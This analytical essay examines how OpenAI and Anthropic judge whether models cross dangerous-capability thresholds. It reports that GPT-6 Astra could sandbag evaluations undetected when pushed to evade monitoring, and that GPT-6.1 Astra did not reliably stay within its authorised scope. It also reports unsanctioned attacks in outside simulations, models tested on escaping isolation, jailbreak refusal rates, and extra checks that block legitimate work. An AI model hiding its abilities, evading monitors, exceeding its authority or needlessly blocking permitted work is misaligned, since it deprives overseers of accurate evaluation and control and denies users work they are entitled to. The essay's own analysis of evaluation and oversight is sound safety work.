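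Anthropic has changed its method as well as its conclusions. Its original 2023 policy specified tests in advance and required a sixfold buffer, so that a somewhat larger model would not cross a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because evaluation science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In the same update, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

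In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required one only for models over the threshold.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities, has also become a more practical concern. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the best models could do this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. But the finding makes a low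 score weaker evidence that a model can't perform an action.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that both inability and control arguments will eventually fail. A control argument usually assumes that a red team can find attacks at least as good as the system's own. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the system is as capable as the experts on the team. Developers would then have to argue that the system is trustworthy based on its propensities.

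### What the current rules require

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second, dated April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The table compares the two companies' rules, using biological and chemical weapons as the example.

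| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Highest settings, best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | No fixed method; regular Risk Reports give the evidence and reasoning |
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
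| Higher threshold | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole process with tools and no human help | A well-resourced team can use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists |
| Safeguards | Before release at the lower threshold; during development too at the higher one | Filters, access controls and security at both thresholds, covering more uses at the higher one |
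| Final decision | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

Both companies measure some of these abilities against a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI compares a novice's chances of success with what they would have been using the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each of four generations of models made a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single increase would look dramatic, but the novice would end up about 2.9 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

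OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get from a model. Taken literally, a lower bound can't show that a model is unable to do something. OpenAI's safety group may still conclude that a model is below a threshold if its scores are low enough, but this conclusion is provisional because OpenAI promises to reassess as elicitation improves. Significant changes in how the model is deployed can also reopen it. In September, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

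Anthropic's approach is more flexible. The company says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument. This lets evaluators adopt better tests as soon as they exist, but outsiders have no preset passing mark to compare the result with. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

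A threshold can also include a cost limit. One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model that could do the work only at 20 times the cost would have the ability but would not meet that condition.

The EU's Code of Practice gives more weight to realistic use. It asks developers to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and also to test the model with the scaffolds and tools that developers expect it to have in deployment. Matching an attacker's elicitation gives an upper estimate for that attacker, while matching deployment conditions gives an estimate for ordinary use, so a developer who does both should report two results. OpenAI describes its practices for the EU in a separate document, the *Frontier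 Governance Framework*, which, unlike its Preparedness Framework, relies on legal thresholds for computing power.

The same test result could lead a company to different decisions in different years, because some safety commitments depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's plans for chemical and biological weapons risks apply whatever its competitors do. But for models that could automate AI research, its firm commitments to delay depend on whether it is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong protections. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

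### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold for cybersecurity, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

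On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary, but the company still paused all internal work with Astra where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

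"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the evidence, and it would be true whether OpenAI thought there was a 10% or a 90% chance that Astra had the ability. The announcement gave no probability, so readers could tell that OpenAI's inability argument had failed but not how close the model was to the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, replaced this with a positive finding. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

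In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it.

These successes are strong evidence that Astra can do such things, since a model is very unlikely to produce a working attack on a browser by luck. They are less conclusive evidence that it meets the threshold as OpenAI wrote it, because the published examples cover only a few targets, while the first condition refers to "many" and to flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, which its framework allows. Outsiders cannot derive the Critical rating from the published examples, though they can check that the examples are impressive.

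OpenAI judged what the model can do "with the right tools and access". Its published test results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the default product, so they do not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI named no outside evaluator for its September finding, although it had said in August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations. In a later test by AISI, Astra took over a simulated network that had strong security but no defenders, which gives some independent support for a high rating.

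The decision to release Astra depended on a separate judgement that its safeguards made the risk acceptably small. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past refusal, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on refusals alone, but adds filters, closer monitoring of risky accounts and a system that can stop an agent's unauthorised actions. Judging the deployed system requires knowing how often an attacker gets through all of these layers, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

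Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not define "adequate". OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Version 2 gives readers no standard for checking OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had already criticised it for leaving very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

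### The same ability with different users and safeguards

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons in the table, but not CB-2, the higher one. The thresholds involve different users as well as different levels of difficulty. For CB-1, an evaluator assesses whether the model significantly helps someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For CB-2, the user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the model has to replace expertise that only a few hundred people have.

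In the first judgement, Anthropic accepts that the model has a dangerous ability, so it has to rely on safeguards. The second is still an argument that the model lacks the relevant ability. That argument could fail even if every test score were accurate, because few evaluators can assemble such a team, give it enough time and check whether a new weapon would work. A test with ordinary biologists could miss help that only specialists would know how to use.

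The judgement also depends on how the threshold is defined. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic changed the CB-2 definition in May 2026 from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but assisting a team seems easier than replacing a world-leading specialist, so a model might meet the old definition and not the new one. Anyone comparing CB-2 judgements from before and after the change should check which definition applied.

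Under Anthropic's policy, its own Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to deploy a model. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, can also request a review. A judgement that a model has not reached CB-2 therefore does not automatically go to an outside reviewer.

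Anthropic released one model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An argument that the underlying model cannot do something covers both products, but an argument that relies on safeguards has to be made separately for each.

Suppose a model without safeguards answers 60 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, and two products use that model with different filters. If the first filter stops 57 of the correct answers and the second stops 30, users receive three correct answers from the first product and 30 from the second. Only these last two figures describe products that people can use. The 60 still matters for protecting the model against theft, because a thief could remove the filter. Anthropic recommends that developers consider both product use and theft.

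OpenAI made a similar distinction in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model Critical, the same as Astra. The main safeguard for GPT-6 Cyber is limiting who can use it, since it is meant to do the work that ordinary customers cannot get Astra to do.

The evidence for that rating comes partly from real software. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity. The researchers also used the model to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla's classification is an outside check on the Firefox flaws, but not on the rating. The totals reflect what skilled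 people can do with the model, so they don't establish what it can do without human intervention.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of its authority

OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different kind of reason, one that concerned the model's propensity. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

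The acceptable rate of an unwanted action depends on where the model runs and how many people use it. The same rate could be acceptable in a small, isolated test but unacceptable in a public product.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process in which the company requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended before giving it wider access. OpenAI reviews each model and its safeguards before moving it from research to use by employees, and again before releasing it to the public. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's tendencies, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

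OpenAI checks the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This tests reachable capability, which OpenAI had misjudged before the Hugging Face incident. If the models held back, the barriers would look stronger than they are, so the test needs the same precautions against sandbagging as any other test of ability.

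OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both bodies are internal. AISI's simulations give good reason to involve outside testers as well, because GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in them after showing no such behaviour in some of OpenAI's own tests.

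### Precautionary ceilings

A developer that is unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability can treat it as if it does. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. Its framework also recommends that, if evaluators cannot overcome sandbagging, they use a cautious upper estimate of how the model would perform without it. Anthropic's early sabotage report similarly addressed the risk without waiting for agreement on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

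The main reason for precaution is that a developer can within days relax safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but cannot recall published weights or undo a successful attack on a hospital. Another reason is that weak elicitation and sandbagging make models look less capable than they are. Astra illustrates the benefit of precaution, since OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it published the finding that the model met the Critical threshold.

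Precaution also has drawbacks, many of which affect honest users. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. A security team that cannot use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems may leave them unfixed, and an attacker with another tool could exploit them.

The more fundamental objection is that a ceiling doesn't distinguish between deployments. Astra has the same ability in a public chatbot, with a security team's permissions and on a thief's computer, but the risks are very different. If a regulator applied the same restrictions to all three, a developer would gain nothing by adding safeguards to the chatbot. And if developers rated every new model Critical because they could not rule that level out, the rating would no longer help decide which models need the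 most attention.

Whether a mistake can be reversed also matters. The commentary on OpenAI's framework argues that when a model runs on the developer's own servers, people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is a reasonable argument for accepting more uncertainty with such models than with models whose weights are published. The argument is weaker for an agent that can do serious damage in a single run, and it assumes the developer would be willing to withdraw a profitable product.

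The objection is a good reason not to use a ceiling as the only measure, but ceilings are still useful. A developer can use the cautious estimate for the model to decide how well to protect the weights and how thoroughly to test the safeguards. It can then judge each product by what its users could achieve with those safeguards in place. For a hospital that wants to draft discharge letters with Astra, the Critical rating is little help in predicting the quality of the letters, but it is a reason to be careful about which of the hospital's computers the system can reach.
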